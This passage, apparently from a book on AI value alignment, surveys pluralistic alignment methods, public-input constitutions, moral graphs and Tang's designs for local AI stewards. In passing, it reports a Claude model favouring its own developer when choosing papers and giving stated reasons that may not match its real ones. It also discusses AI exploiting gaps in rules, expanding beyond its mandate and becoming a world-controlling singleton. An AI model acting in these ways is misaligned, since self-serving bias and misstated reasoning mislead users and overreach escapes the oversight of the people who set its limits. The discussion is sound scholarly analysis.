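Leibo and colleagues want to stop asking how to align AI with human values and ask an older question instead: "How can we live together?" They take their central image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. Communities are the patches, and courts, parliaments, traffic laws and habits of compromise are the stitches. People who disagree with a judge's ruling can still obey it because they think the process was legitimate.

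For AI, this means judging a system by whether its behaviour suits the setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps write comedy and unacceptable from one that gives technical support. The team recommend four principles. An AI should have information about the situation it is used in, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, those norms should keep changing in response to feedback, and authority over them should be divided among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The company that provides the underlying model would still maintain basic safety limits.

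Such an arrangement could protect against epistemic capture, because a community that sets its own norms keeps a rival standard in use. But it needs rules for disputes between communities, and those rules can't be neutral about everything. The team's example is a baker who refuses on religious grounds to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A court can settle the case without deciding who is right about marriage, but it still has to decide whether the baker may refuse.

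A commenter on the forum version raises the harder case of a community that regards some atrocity as essential to its culture. The commenter would rather stop the atrocity than compromise. Leibo and colleagues allow for condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, but they treat this as a principle that societies have good practical reasons to defend, not as a timeless truth. Their higher-level standard is peaceful coexistence, which leaves far more room for different ways of life than a complete moral code would.

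Peace is a poor test for capture, because a population that has forgotten how to question its standards may have very few conflicts. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that stability can come from coercion or inertia. A community could also use its customised AI to capture its own members, especially children who never hear from other communities. To prevent this, outsiders would have to insist that every community let its members encounter other views, and some would see that as an imposition.

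The team holds that standards of evidence depend on culture as much as any other norm does, although it accepts that better information can settle some disputes. If no standard of evidence is better than another, a population could change its standards but never correct them, so it's hard to explain what a captured population has lost. The patchwork doesn't depend on this claim. Someone who believes in moral truth could support the same institutions because nobody can yet be sure of having found it.

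### If small differences in values become large

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a standard argument for fearing AI and applies it to people. The argument often features an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole accessible universe into them. Carlsmith asks whether one person's values, pursued with the same power, would look any better to someone else. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

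1. Value is fragile. In Yudkowsky's examples, a future that had everything people care about except variety, contact with reality or consciousness would be nearly worthless.
2. Two sets of values may agree about familiar situations and come apart in extreme ones. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to the poor, but their ideal universes might have almost nothing in common.
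3. A sufficiently powerful agent would search a vast range of possibilities for the one it likes best, and so would end up in extreme territory.
4. People's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best possible experience, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value.
5. Reflection needn't remove these differences. Reality corrects false predictions, but on the view of ethics that Yudkowsky shares, nothing similar corrects a coherent set of values.

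If all this is right, most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other. A person might even be one relative to their later self, if reading a book or falling in love changes their values a little. Carlsmith presents this conclusion as following from the usual assumptions unless something blocks the inference, but he doesn't endorse it.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Ann and Ben each score a million possible futures, and their scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve for two quantities) with a correlation of 0.9. Ann's favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average on her own scale and, on average, about 4.4 on Ben's. Ben's own favourite would also have scored about 4.9 on his scale, so he loses only a tenth of what he could have gained. But if their scores are unrelated in the region where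 Ann's favourite lies, Ben can expect no better than a random future from that region. The danger comes from the correlation breaking down at the extremes, which a small difference in values doesn't guarantee. Carlsmith says the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens.

One reply is that people's values would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that selfish wants are easily satisfied, so a person who controlled galaxies would have plenty left over for others. That may be true of many people, but then developers might be able to give an AI wants that are just as easily satisfied. That would also weaken the original case for fearing AI.

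Carlsmith himself questions the third step. People with different values live together partly because none of them has enough power to remake the world, so alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. The danger comes from a singleton, a single agent or order that effectively controls the whole world, whoever's values it has. If so, the search for the one correct objective is misguided, because a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous in a singleton but harmless in an AI with many equals.

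Values still matter under a balance of power. A world divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks would have no dictator, but humans might not survive in it. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but don't need to rule. This still requires a judgment about what is good, but only a rough one that people with quite different ideals could share.

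A commenter on the essay objects that if adding agents with different values to the world were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, and it doesn't seem to be. This is a good reply to anyone who fears every new agent, but not to someone worried about a singleton, because population growth spreads power among more people, while a singleton would have nearly all of it.

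### Doing what the user means

Many technical researchers think alignment can avoid these questions. On their view, known as intent alignment, an AI should try to do what its user wants. Researchers then need a general method for getting a system to carry out a task as the user meant it, but not a definition of the good. Society would decide what people may use these systems for as it does with other technologies, through markets, laws and public pressure.

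Defenders of this approach also expect it to tolerate mistakes much better than maximising some definition of the good, which requires a nearly perfect definition for the reasons Carlsmith describes. A system that builds one spaceship with ordinary common sense and then stops can misunderstand its instructions slightly without doing much harm.

Critics reply that common sense includes moral and social sense, so an AI that relies on it still relies on values. Defenders answer that children learn common sense without a theory of ethics, and that a language model can learn it from text. This is a fair answer to the charge that researchers must first solve moral philosophy. But children learn the common sense of a particular community. If a woman asks a chatbot to write to her dying grandmother, some families would think it common sense to mention the illness, and others to leave it out. Unless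 she tells the chatbot what her family would want, it has to guess, and if it guesses the same way for millions of people, it is applying a single standard.

Intent alignment works best for narrow tasks, such as translating a contract. It gives much less guidance when people ask for help because they don't yet know what they want. The man who asks whether to move his mother into a care home has no intention about whether the answer should treat duty as a separate question. Even when a request is narrow, the model's own values can affect the response. Betley and colleagues, for example, found that a Claude model favoured its developer when choosing research papers.

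The developer also has to decide which requests the AI should refuse, and whose intentions it should follow when they conflict. If the son wants a letter that will persuade his mother to move, the letter affects her even though she isn't the user. If a government controls the system, intent alignment would serve the government's intentions, so the ministry that made everyone use its own chatbot could have a perfectly intent-aligned one.

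Intent alignment therefore avoids some value choices but moves most of them to users. This is a gain, because millions of people with different aims then decide what AI is for. The developer still sets defaults, which matter most to users who have no firm view of their own. If users' intentions also come to depend on the AI's earlier answers, as the third premise suggests, following those intentions faithfully would do little to correct the defaults.

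### Principles that people could accept as fair

In a 2020 paper, Iason Gabriel assumes that people will keep disagreeing about morality. He argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite this, rather than the true moral theory. He discusses three ways to do so. We could look for principles that different traditions already support for their own reasons, such as human rights. We could ask what principles people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their idea of a good life. Or we could combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method.

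Each of these approaches has a familiar weakness. Both sides of the assisted dying debate can appeal to human rights, one to the right to life and the other to control over one's own body. What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance depends on how cautious we assume they are. And reasonable voting rules can produce different results from the same votes, as they did for the 23 voters.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that intent alignment and the popular aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless are both incomplete, because they give too little guidance when an AI's actions affect several parties, and that neither is justified to the people affected. They propose that developers align AI with principles that come out of a fair process and can differ between contexts. On this view, the letter to the mother would have to meet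 a standard that she too could accept, even though she gave the AI no instructions.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, rather than satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. The people with a stake in that role should negotiate the norms. A tutor, for example, should help a pupil understand a problem even if the pupil would rather be given the answer. People who disagree about the meaning of life can often agree on what a good tutor does, so this approach doesn't require adding up everyone's values.

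Aligning an AI to the norms of its role is most convincing for roles that already exist, because teachers, doctors and judges have argued about their duties for centuries. A general-purpose assistant has no such history. It may act as tutor, doctor and priest in a single conversation, and somebody has to decide which role's norms apply when a man asks about his mother. Norms for a role this broad would look much like a constitution, so people would still disagree about values when they negotiated what an assistant is for.

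In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) ask what reason a person has to accept an AI's answer to a morally controversial question. The reason could be epistemic, if the method used to align the AI makes its answer likely to be right, or political, if the method makes the answer legitimate even for those who think it wrong. They argue that crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and Constitutional AI provide neither kind of reason.

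A comparison with elections illustrates the political half of this criticism. People who lose an election have some reason to accept the result, because they had a vote and can campaign again. When seventy labelers outvote thirty on assisted dying, most users have had no vote, and few know that a vote took place. But the criticism applies only to controversial answers, which are a small part of what people ask chatbots for. It also applies to current methods, not to the fair process that Gabriel and Keeling describe. Schuster and Kilov regard the problem as open, not insoluble, and a constitution written with the public's help might partly solve it.

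Even a perfect process would rest on the single higher-level standard that an AI's principles must be justifiable to everyone as equals. Not everyone accepts this standard. A believer who thinks God has settled a question may see no reason to bargain over it with people who reject the answer. Leibo and colleagues argue more generally that any supposedly neutral set of minimal principles brings in assumptions from a particular moral tradition.

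Whether this matters depends on what the AI uses the standard for. If fairness is a rule for what an AI may do, it leaves people free to live by very different values, much as a country's constitution does. Using it to answer personal questions is more worrying. An assistant that approached every problem by looking for terms everyone involved could accept might ask the man what would be fair to him, his mother and his sister. That is a reasonable question, but if he and everyone he knows learned to ask only that one, they could again overlook what he owes his mother in particular.

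## Training one model to represent many value systems

A developer could also stop looking for principles that everyone accepts and train one model to represent several value systems. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other two.

### One question answered three ways

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether ageing parents should move in with their children. In the users' country, 55 per cent of people would say yes, 35 per cent would say no and 10 per cent would be unsure.

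| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer to this question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the range of reasonable answers in one reply | Sets out the case for moving in, the case against, and why some people can't decide |
| Steerable | Adopts the perspective a user asks for | Tells a user whose family puts duty first that the parent should move in, and argues from duty |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population does | Says yes to about 55 of every 100 people who ask, no to 35, and "I'm not sure" to 10 |

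Standard training does none of these reliably. If the reward model fitted the three shares exactly and the starting model gave each answer equally often, training with β = 0.1 would produce a model that says yes 99 times out of 100.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, though a developer may add restrictions, for example for safety. Someone has to decide how many people make a significant swath. If 2 per cent of the country thinks a daughter should give up her job to look after her father, a narrow window excludes that view, while a wide one may make it look like one of the main positions. The team suggests stating how much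 support each answer has, but adds that the models of 2024 were bad at this.

Epistemic capture requires wide reliance on the same standards, control over them, and the loss of the means to contest them. Overton pluralism helps preserve the means to contest them, because every user meets rival views. But it doesn't change who controls the standards, since one model still selects and words all the views.

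Steering lets different families ask for different standards, so fewer people rely on the same ones. But it only helps users who know there is another perspective to ask for, and it can confirm what they already think. For example, a son who has privately settled on a care home can request the outlook that agrees with him, and will get better arguments for it than he could have found himself.

The developer still decides which perspectives to allow, and a label as broad as "Catholic" may produce a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, points out that a model hasn't represented a group just because its answer changes when a user names that group. A proper test compares the new answer with what members of the group say. It should also include questions on which groups agree, to check whether the model exaggerates their differences.

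Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating a population, for instance to test a survey before paying to run it. It is an odd way to give advice, because a user who happens to get a yes isn't told that a third of the country would have said no. The country keeps its range of opinion, so she might hear the other side from a neighbour who got a different answer. But matching a population also reproduces its prejudices. If 30 per cent of people think that daughters, not sons, should care for their parents, a perfectly matched model will tell three users in ten the same. Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable answers, but this again raises the question of who decides what is reasonable. A chatbot with users in every country also has no obvious population to match.

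Wu and Bodhwani show with a made-up example that a good match can hide serious errors, and the same could happen here. Suppose the country consists of two equally large communities, one split 80–15–5 between yes, no and unsure, and the other 30–55–15. The national split is then 55–35–10. A model that swapped the two communities' views would still match the national figures. A model that answered yes 55 times and no 45 times in every 100 answers would differ from the national figures in only a tenth of its answers, but it would never represent anyone who is undecided.

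### How many views current models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful measurement of Overton pluralism so far. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. They counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group rated it at least 4 on average.

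The models covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the views on average. Combining the best answer to each view from any of the eight models raised coverage to only 69 per cent. On a measure that gives larger groups more weight, seven of the eight scored below an imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on every question. The team's explanation is that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, and that ratings in large groups may be especially noisy. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the strict threshold rather than from missing views.

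This method lets the public define the window, which is easier to defend than a developer's list. But the public here is American, so a view of filial duty that is common in Japan but rare in the United States might not count. The models are also at least a generation old now.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with political slant for seven of the models, using slant ratings from an earlier study. Models that covered more views tended to be rated as more slanted, which suggests that neutrality and pluralism are different. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense because a bland centrist reply can avoid offending either party while representing hardly anyone's views.

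Newer benchmarks get their lists of views elsewhere. Mundada, Surana and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, use real crowd discussions. Their program splits the discussions into single opinions, groups similar ones, and has a language model judge which groups of opinions an answer expresses. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) uses no categories and compares models' open-ended writing with individual people's responses. Wu and Bodhwani say a benchmark should also check what share of the views in an answer are held by real people, because otherwise a model could raise its score by inventing positions. They found only four studies that tested Overton pluralism against a clearly defined group of people, and none of these looked at particular countries or social groups.

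*POW* (2025) found that most models seemed unable or unwilling to express positions of the authoritarian left or the liberal right, and suggests that their developers may consider such positions too radical. In practice, a developer already sets the range of positions its model will express, whether or not it has written that range down.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a more optimistic reading of the evidence that training narrows a model's answers, attributing most of the apparent narrowing to a change in form. Before alignment training, a model asked the same question many times gives many short answers, some of them irrelevant. Afterwards, it gives longer answers that are more alike but each combine the content of several earlier ones. If this is right, training replaces distributional pluralism with some Overton pluralism, although the low coverage scores suggest that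 much is lost in the process.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more views without a user having to ask. Each model writes a list of perspectives on a situation, followed by a summary. A program awards points for the share of reference perspectives found in the list, for perspectives that don't repeat each other, and for keeping to the format. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase the total. This confirms that one score can reward pluralism, provided that it scores the whole reply.

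Training raised the average coverage score of a three-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, from 17 to 47 out of 100. Prompting the untrained version to give several perspectives raised the score only to 27.

The reference perspectives are the weakness, because a language model wrote them and people reviewed them later. Fu's team then had a model add more wherever a situation had fewer than five. The trained model has therefore learned to reproduce mostly another model's account of what people disagree about. If that account described duty to parents only as a feeling of guilt, an answer that treated it as anything else would earn no points for doing so.

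### Separate scores for separate groups

A developer can look for groups in the labelers' choices instead of listing views. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method for this, MaxMin-RLHF, after proving that a shared reward model underserves distinctive groups. The developer picks a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. A program assigns every labeler to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its own labelers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Labelers don't have to state their religion or party. In a test with two groups of simulated labelers, the program sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round.

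The team then trained a language model on these rewards, always putting the worst-served group first, and compared the results with the model they had started from, using GPT-4 as the judge. In one of three datasets, the answers won these shares of the comparisons:

| Training | Judged by group A's tastes | Judged by group B's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, worst-served group first | 57.5% | 60.0% |
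| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, ten labelers from A for each from B | 55.1% | 45.1% |

When the minority was small, training with a single reward made the model worse by the minority's standards. The new method helped both groups. But the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 acted as both the labelers and the judge.

A rule that protects the worst-off group does not take group size into account. Suppose that the yes camp and the no camp each gain 1 from their own answer and nothing from the other. Leaving the undecided aside, the rule would have the model say yes half the time and no half the time, even if the camps stood at 85 and 5 per cent. The rule protects a group with cruel views just as much as it protects a religious minority, so somebody has to decide which groups qualify. The number of groups the developer looks for also matters, since two reward models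 can't represent three outlooks. *MPO* (2025) adds that competing objectives make training unstable and that several reward models require more resources than one.

MaxMin-RLHF accounts for values that training would otherwise discard, but by itself it does not remove any of the three conditions of capture. The model may answer with a compromise acceptable to each group, and a user who reads that answer cannot tell that the groups disagreed.

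### Several models consulted by one

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains six separate small "community" models, each on news or social media from the left, centre or right. A large model uses their comments only when it answers a question. For an Overton answer, it summarises all six comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective. For a distributional answer, it calculates its probability of giving each reply after reading each comment, then averages these probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population. In the country with two equal communities, accurate models of both would reproduce the 55–35–10 split.

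Coverage of a reference list of values rose by an average of 68.5 per cent over the alternatives, and the match with real distributions of opinion improved by at least 10.9 per cent. Steering, which was tested by asking ChatGPT to answer survey questions as a particular social group would, improved less. ChatGPT picked the group's most common answer 53 per cent of the time alone and 56 per cent of the time with help from the community models.

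Fu and colleagues report that their single small model covers about 19 per cent more than a modular system and costs less to run. However, the modular design has a political advantage. Anyone can add a model for a neglected community without retraining the large one, even if the large one is a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. The religious school that can't afford to train a chatbot from scratch might manage a small model of its own tradition. One company would then no longer control the standards, whereas it would keep that control however well it trained its own model.

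The large model would keep some control, since it writes the summary. The choice of communities also matters, because six models trained on political material might produce good arguments about taxes but nothing distinctive about parents. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every model counts equally, a community can double its influence by splitting one perspective into two.

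### Moral parliaments

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the moral parliament for a single person who can't decide between moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. An AI could simulate such a parliament for a whole society, giving each outlook seats in proportion to how many people hold it.

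Out of 100 delegates, 55 would favour the parent moving in, 35 would oppose it and 10 would be undecided. Under majority rule, the 55 have no reason to bargain. In one version of the proposal, the delegates therefore negotiate as though a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. If the undecided abstain, the opponents have a 39 per cent chance of winning, so the majority has something to lose. If the opponents mainly object that a daughter would have to give up her job, the two sides might agree that the parent should move in and the family should pay for daytime help.

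This kind of bargaining accounts for how much each side cares about each part of a question, which pairwise comparisons of answers don't record. But somebody has to define the outlooks and decide how many seats each one gets. If one model plays all the delegates, they may also share its assumptions about what counts as a good argument. The parliament produces one recommendation, so it protects people's ability to contest the result only if they can read the debate and see what each side gave up.

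### Asking the public

A developer can also ask people directly what values a model should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted statements on the discussion platform Polis and voted on each other's. The organisers built the constitution from statements with broad support across groups that otherwise disagreed. Anthropic trained one model on this constitution and another on its own constitution. The company reported that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The two models were about equally capable and had similar political leanings.

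Looking for statements that everyone supports tends to produce vague ones. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists examples from the process, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". People on both sides of the question about ageing parents could vote for the first. The model then has to work out what the right thing is by whatever standards it already has. The public's constitution would therefore guide it least on the subjects that people disagree about most. It is also still one text, with one account of how to weigh values.

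OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) takes a different approach, comparing people's rankings of answers with a model's rankings based on OpenAI's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

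The 80 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks. It is an average, so a tenth of the participants could have agreed only half the time if the rest agreed about 83 per cent of the time. The ranking model was also trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Model Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected a few, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The company also selected the prompts and focused on preferences the crowd shared. It acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and mentions offering several in the future.

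Public input gives outsiders some influence over a model's standards, and repeating the process gives them regular chances to object. This weakens two of the conditions for capture, but only as far as the company allows. Public input doesn't reduce the number of people who rely on the same model.

Two large datasets let other researchers work with more varied preferences. PRISM contains ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to conversations with 21 models, linked to the raters' profiles. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took 45 of their 60 questions from it. The later Community Alignment dataset has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Its creators noticed that people's choices can't show how much their preferences differ when the available answers are all alike, so they generated answers that were meant to diverge. Wu and Bodhwani conclude more generally that respondents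 cannot choose a view that none of the options expresses. If all four answers about an ailing mother treat duty as guilt, no ranking of them will show that anybody sees it differently. Either dataset can help a model represent varied preferences only if a developer trains on it in a way that preserves the disagreement.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a way to represent values that was more precise than slogans and reflected people's experience better than a vote. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, for reasons beyond just getting the choice made. When someone is looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation is a value, but needing the restaurant to be open is not.

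They tried their method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the reply should take into account, and summarised the answer on a "values card".
2. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from the value on one card to the value on another. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
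3. Where a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the first card to the second, valid for that type of situation. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph.
4. PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages, ranked the cards. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a card that other arrows already point to.

The resulting graph had 85 values connected by 100 arrows, and the typical participant spent 15 minutes on the process. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and about as many thought their own value was placed fairly. The process scored higher on such questions than two Polis discussions the team ran for comparison. It also seemed to give weight to relevant experience. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank list as more people took part, but fell slightly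 in a simple vote count.

In one comparison, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. This counts somewhat against Overton pluralism.

The interview is the weakest part because it can leave out participants' moral claims. Some people began with a statement such as "Abortion is murder", which the team regards as ideology rather than a value. The chatbot kept asking what they paid attention to in their own lives until it could write a card. But a card about how to support a frightened girl omits the claim that abortion is wrong for everybody. In the team's favour, 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card, and those who had started with slogans felt no less well represented.

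The stories raise a similar problem because the researchers had GPT-4 write each one so that the change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They list the model's bias as a limitation. If GPT-4 can write an equally convincing story in the opposite direction, the participants' agreement is weak evidence of a gain in wisdom. Researchers could test this by showing some people the reversed story. Without such a test, a process meant to discover people's values could become what Wihbey calls AI aligning with itself.

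In principle, the graph makes a model's standards easier to contest, because a user could trace an answer to a card and the votes behind it. The study did not train a model, so it is unknown whether this would work. It is also uncertain whether people in China or Nigeria would converge as these Americans did.

### A constitution for weighing sources and evidence

The methods described so far deal mainly with what to value, but epistemic capture also involves standards of evidence. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes that developers write down how a model should form its judgments, including when it should take into account who is speaking.

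Loi's motivation comes from an experiment in which six AI systems rated the strength of short arguments from 0 to 1, giving 2,976 ratings in total. Loi changed only the organisation named as an argument's source, and started a new conversation for each rating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. An argument about civil rights got nearly the same rating from both, 0.72 and 0.74. A simple preference for one organisation would have shifted both ratings equally, so the model more likely marked an argument down when its supposed author seemed unlikely to have made it. Two of the six systems showed only small effects.

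In earlier, less controlled tests, Loi found the same model defending opposite rules. In one conversation it wrote that an argument's strength depends on its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it, and in another it stressed the importance of considering the source. Each rule is sensible in some settings, but the model had no stated way of choosing between them.

One remedy would be a constitution that tells the model to ignore the source of a claim. Loi calls this kind of constitution "Platonic" because it assumes that its authors can specify correct reasoning in advance. It suits mathematics, where anyone can check a proof, but most claims can't be checked that way. When a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, the admission deserves extra weight because it goes against the speaker's interests, and a model that ignored the source would miss this. Loi prefers a "Liberal" constitution,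 which sets out procedures that keep a model's reasoning open to challenge but doesn't prescribe its conclusions.

It has eight principles. A model should make its reasons visible, show where its claims come from, express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and represent disagreements fairly. It should answer challenges with reasons, change its approach for good reasons but not under pressure alone, judge the same content the same way however it is phrased, and give credit to testimony when the speaker had something to lose by giving it. Four further guidelines direct the model to ask what position a source would be expected to take, what the source would lose by departing from that position, whether the claim can be checked directly, and what the source is in a position to know. The model should also judge separately whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible,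 and whether the source really made the argument. GPT-6 Sol may have mixed up these judgments when it gave CODEPINK a low rating.

Under such a constitution, a chatbot advising the man with the ailing mother could no longer treat surveys of residents as evidence and his priest's advice as opinion without saying so. It would have to explain that the surveys are a good guide to how residents feel, and that the priest is a better source on what his church teaches about duty. The man could then disagree with how the chatbot had weighed the two.

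This is a more direct response to the loss of means to contest than the other methods are, because it makes the standards themselves visible. But Loi leaves open how to build it into a model and hasn't tested whether it works. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its judgment, as Loi acknowledges and as Betley and colleagues' tests of Claude suggest.

The Liberal constitution also has a standard of its own. Loi tests a rule by asking whether anyone who wants inquiry to be cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. A believer who thinks scripture has settled a question may not want inquiry into it to correct itself, in which case the test doesn't count the believer's objections. If every major chatbot adopted the same eight principles, a whole population could still come to weigh evidence the same way, although people could read the rules and argue about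 them.

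## Keeping many AI systems with different values

Even if one model learns to represent many outlooks, a single developer still controls it. Some writers therefore prefer many AI systems, with different values and different people in charge. No system would have to be fair to everyone, because people could use another.

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021) gives an early version of this view. Its seven authors include the economist Daron Acemoglu and Kate Crawford, who exposed ImageNet's hidden categories. The paper objects to the aim of building autonomous systems that generally outperform people, because it puts money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers, whose worldview "will travel as their systems do". It compares this to Soviet central planning, which failed partly because planners couldn't know enough about local conditions.

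The comparison only partly fits chatbots. A chatbot learns about local conditions from each user, for example when a man describes his mother's health and what his priest told him. But the developer decides centrally how the model weighs those things.

Siddarth and colleagues think AI ethics and more diverse staff can't solve the problem, just as a more diverse aristocracy wouldn't have made France's Old Regime fair. By that reasoning, training one model to represent many outlooks wouldn't be enough either. They propose "digital plurality", a mixture of approaches with three commitments: technology should complement human abilities, people should help to choose its goals, and different projects should build on each other. Wikipedia is one of their examples. But they want all these approaches to stay within a human rights framework, so their proposal keeps one shared standard.

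### Local stewards with built-in limits

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister (2016–2024), describes a more detailed design in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind. The talk starts from the prospect of AI that works thousands of times faster than people. At that speed, nobody could step in before a bad outcome spread, and an AI could exploit the gap between the letter of a rule and its purpose. Tang instead draws on the ethics of care, especially Joan Tronto's work, which begins with relationships and with noticing what people need.

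The framework has six parts, the first four of which form a loop. Suppose a town runs an AI that advises families on care for ageing parents. Attentiveness means noticing that some families feel it dismisses their sense of duty. Responsibility means someone commits to fixing this, and competence means engineers test the new version safely before anyone relies on it. Responsiveness means the families judge whether the new version is better and can appeal if it isn't. Solidarity, the fifth part, means arranging laws and markets to reward cooperation, for instance by letting people take their contacts with them when they leave a platform.

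The sixth part, symbiosis, keeps each AI local. Tang borrows the idea of a *kami*, a spirit in Japan's Shinto tradition that may belong to one river or forest and has no ambition to manage the next one. An AI has no such natural modesty, so Tang wants engineers and communities to impose it:

- A resource cap limits what the AI can use. The town's adviser couldn't buy more computing power to extend its own reach.
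- A sunset timer sets an expiry date, after which the adviser stops unless the town renews it.
- Under a non-expansion pact, it stays out of other AIs' work.
- Any wider scope needs fresh democratic authority. If the hospital wanted the adviser to allocate beds as well, residents would have to agree first.

Tang accepts that "imperial creep" beyond the original mandate is a real danger without such limits. Two further principles govern relations between the AIs. Federation means they agree on shared rules for dealing with each other, much as countries agree on trade law. Subsidiarity means the most local body that can solve a problem does so, and a national AI gets involved only when a city can't solve it.

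If this worked, it would weaken two of the conditions for epistemic capture, because fewer people would rely on the same standards and no single company would control them. It might also help people contest those standards. The man with the ailing mother belongs to a town, a parish and a family, so he might hear about safety from one steward and duty from another. Tang relies on such overlaps to stop any one AI from dominating "the whole person".

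Tang distinguishes vertical alignment, which makes an AI loyal to the people it serves, from horizontal alignment, which stops loyal AIs from deepening conflicts between those people. The framework mainly addresses horizontal alignment. It also assumes a commitment to democratic values, so a community that rejected democracy would have little reason to adopt it.

### Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertising

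Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where fraudsters were using faked videos of famous people to advertise investments. The government wanted to act without censoring the internet. In March 2024 it texted 200,000 random phone numbers. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, reports 1,760 valid responses. On 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups.

AI systems transcribed the discussions and combined the groups' proposals, such as making platforms liable for the money victims lose. Tang stresses that the AI only facilitated, and that participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea went further. The final package won over 85 per cent support across party lines, according to Tang's talk, and amendments passed within months. Advertisers on social media now have to verify their real names.

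The sample was less representative than it appears from these numbers. Fewer than one in a hundred texts got a valid response, and people who answer an official text about online information may trust the government more than those who ignore it. Participedia also reports that 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners, which is surely more than their share of the population.

It is also hard to say how much the deliberation achieved. In *Democratization*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Tang (2026) says that deepfake adverts have disappeared from Taiwan's social media, but scams have continued. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey* (2026), 75 per cent of respondents had received suspicious messages about investments, though these were not necessarily adverts. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that losses from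 online scams fell by half in the first year of a wider anti-fraud programme. That programme also used AI to detect suspicious bank accounts and gave the public a way to report scam adverts, so the deliberation explains only part of the fall.

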